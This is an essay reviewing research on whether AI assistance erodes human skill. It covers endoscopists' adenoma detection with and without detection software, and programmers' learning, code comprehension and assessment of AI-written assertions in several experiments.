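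Together, the studies suggest that experienced doctors may find fewer adenomas without AI during periods when they often use it. They provide no good evidence that this drop continues after doctors stop using AI, but they are too small to rule out a moderate lasting loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen's group discusses, found no decline in unassisted detection after AI was introduced. It resembles the Polish study more closely than the Norwegian one does, but doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a decline.

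van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter published under the Polish study's title, argue that some loss of practice may be acceptable. A doctor who spends less effort on spotting polyps can spend more on bringing every part of the lining into view, which the software cannot do. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if doctors can no longer manage when the software is absent or misleading. They want hospitals to track detection with and without AI separately and to schedule regular work with it off. In their reply, three of the Polish study's authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for rigorous trials.

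### Doctors who trained with AI

The Polish doctors had learned their skill long before they used AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI prevents trainees from acquiring that skill. It compares three doctors who trained with detection software and three who trained without it, all at one center in Poland. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the study covers the first 1,000 that each did afterward without AI.

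The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% against 7.1%). These results are the opposite of what never-skilling would produce. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the software's frequent alerts, including false ones, taught trainees to inspect the colon thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors did seem to spend about a minute longer on each inspection, but the times were missing for 38% of procedures.

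The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who had different mentors and were not randomly assigned to their training. Six people can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if training made no difference, a random split would put the three most able doctors in the AI group one time in 20.

Still, the result is plausible because when the software draws a box around a spot, the trainee has to look at it and decide whether it is a polyp, and gets practice each time. A programming assistant, by contrast, can do the whole task while the learner watches.

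### Learning a programming library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers who had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. None of the 52 participants had used it before. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other code runs. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

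In early trials on another recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed platforms and checked screen recordings.

The group with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives 67% for the second group in its summary, and a gap of 17 percentage points.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

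The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that reviewers of AI-written code need most. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how the library fails.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the experiment is about experienced people learning a new tool, not beginners learning to program. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group would have known a month later.

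### Asking for code and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings to see how participants had used the assistant, and sorted them into six groups.

| How participants used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
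| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. The two people with the highest scores wrote none of the code themselves but questioned the assistant about it afterward. These two came to understand code they had not worked out for themselves, which would be further evidence against the reproduction requirement if it held for more people.

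But two people are far too few to establish that, and participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well in any group. In a better test, researchers would tell some participants to ask for explanations and others to ask for finished code.

Other experiments fit the same pattern, though their overall results differ. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a typical test taker to about the 61st percentile, and most of it remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help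 lowered later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, which would move a typical person to about the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

So whether AI helps or harms learners on average may depend on how many of them ask it to do the work. But people in all these experiments chose how to use it, so comparing kinds of use gives weaker evidence than comparing people who had AI with people who didn't.

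### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Many programmers now describe what they want, let an AI system write the code, and then review it. They read the changes, run the program and its tests, and either accept the result or ask for corrections. Some companies also use AI for the review. A practitioner's post collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes a company where AI reviews 769 sets of AI-written changes a month.

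Tests catch many errors, but only in the situations that somebody thought to test. A human reviewer has to understand the code well enough to notice the rest. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of code alone, wrote another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted faults in the two finished pieces and in a ready-made solution to the third task, such as a plus changed to a minus or a loop that stopped one step early. Participants did not know until then that they would have to search for faults.

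| | Faults found | Average time per fault, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Code they wrote themselves | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Code they produced with AI | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Code they had never seen | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People therefore understood code they had produced with AI a little less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's code. They also made more mistakes when looking for faults in a stranger's code, where about 13% of the places they marked were fine, compared with about 3% in the other two kinds of code.

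Memory explains part of this. Participants credited their memory of the original code for finding 59.3% of the faults in their own code and 34.3% of those in the AI-assisted code. Memory would not help with a real mistake by an AI system, because the mistake is there from the beginning and the reviewer has no correct version to remember.

The experiment may also overstate how well programmers know the code they write with AI today. For privacy, the researchers ran a fairly small model on their own computers. Given only the task description, it failed one of the three tasks in all ten attempts, so participants had to work on the code themselves to finish that task. A programmer whose AI system gets everything right the first time may know the code little better than a stranger would. In that case the 66.9% would be the more relevant figure, especially as AI had also written the ready-made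 solutions to two of the three tasks.

Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues with a similar result. Fifty-four students built a website, some with a chatbot and others with a coding agent, which does more of the work unprompted. The students who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for.

People were partly aware of the difference. Of the 33 participants in the fault-finding experiment with usable ratings, 12 rated their understanding of their own code higher than that of the AI-assisted code, three rated it lower, and 18 rated both the same. In interviews, all of them agreed that they generally understand AI-written code less well. Six said they compensate by spending more time on the code, and seven ask for smaller pieces at a time. Another seven avoid AI for hobby projects or when they want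 to learn something.

A reviewer could also check a description of what the code should do, without following every line of the code. Programmers can write such descriptions as assertions, which are statements that must be true when the program reaches a certain point. Suppose an AI system writes code to sort a list and adds the assertion that no number in the result is smaller than the one before it. This is correct but incomplete, since code that always returned an empty list would pass. A reviewer has to notice what is missing, much as a mathematician has to notice when a formal statement in Lean is easier to prove than the intended theorem.

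In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions were correct and complete. The programmers did this badly and were too sure of their answers. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who asked for explanations learned more, but they had asked about things they wanted to understand. Kaufman and Murali's participants received explanations whether or not they had a question, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Explaining what an assertion means also doesn't reveal what the assertion leaves out.
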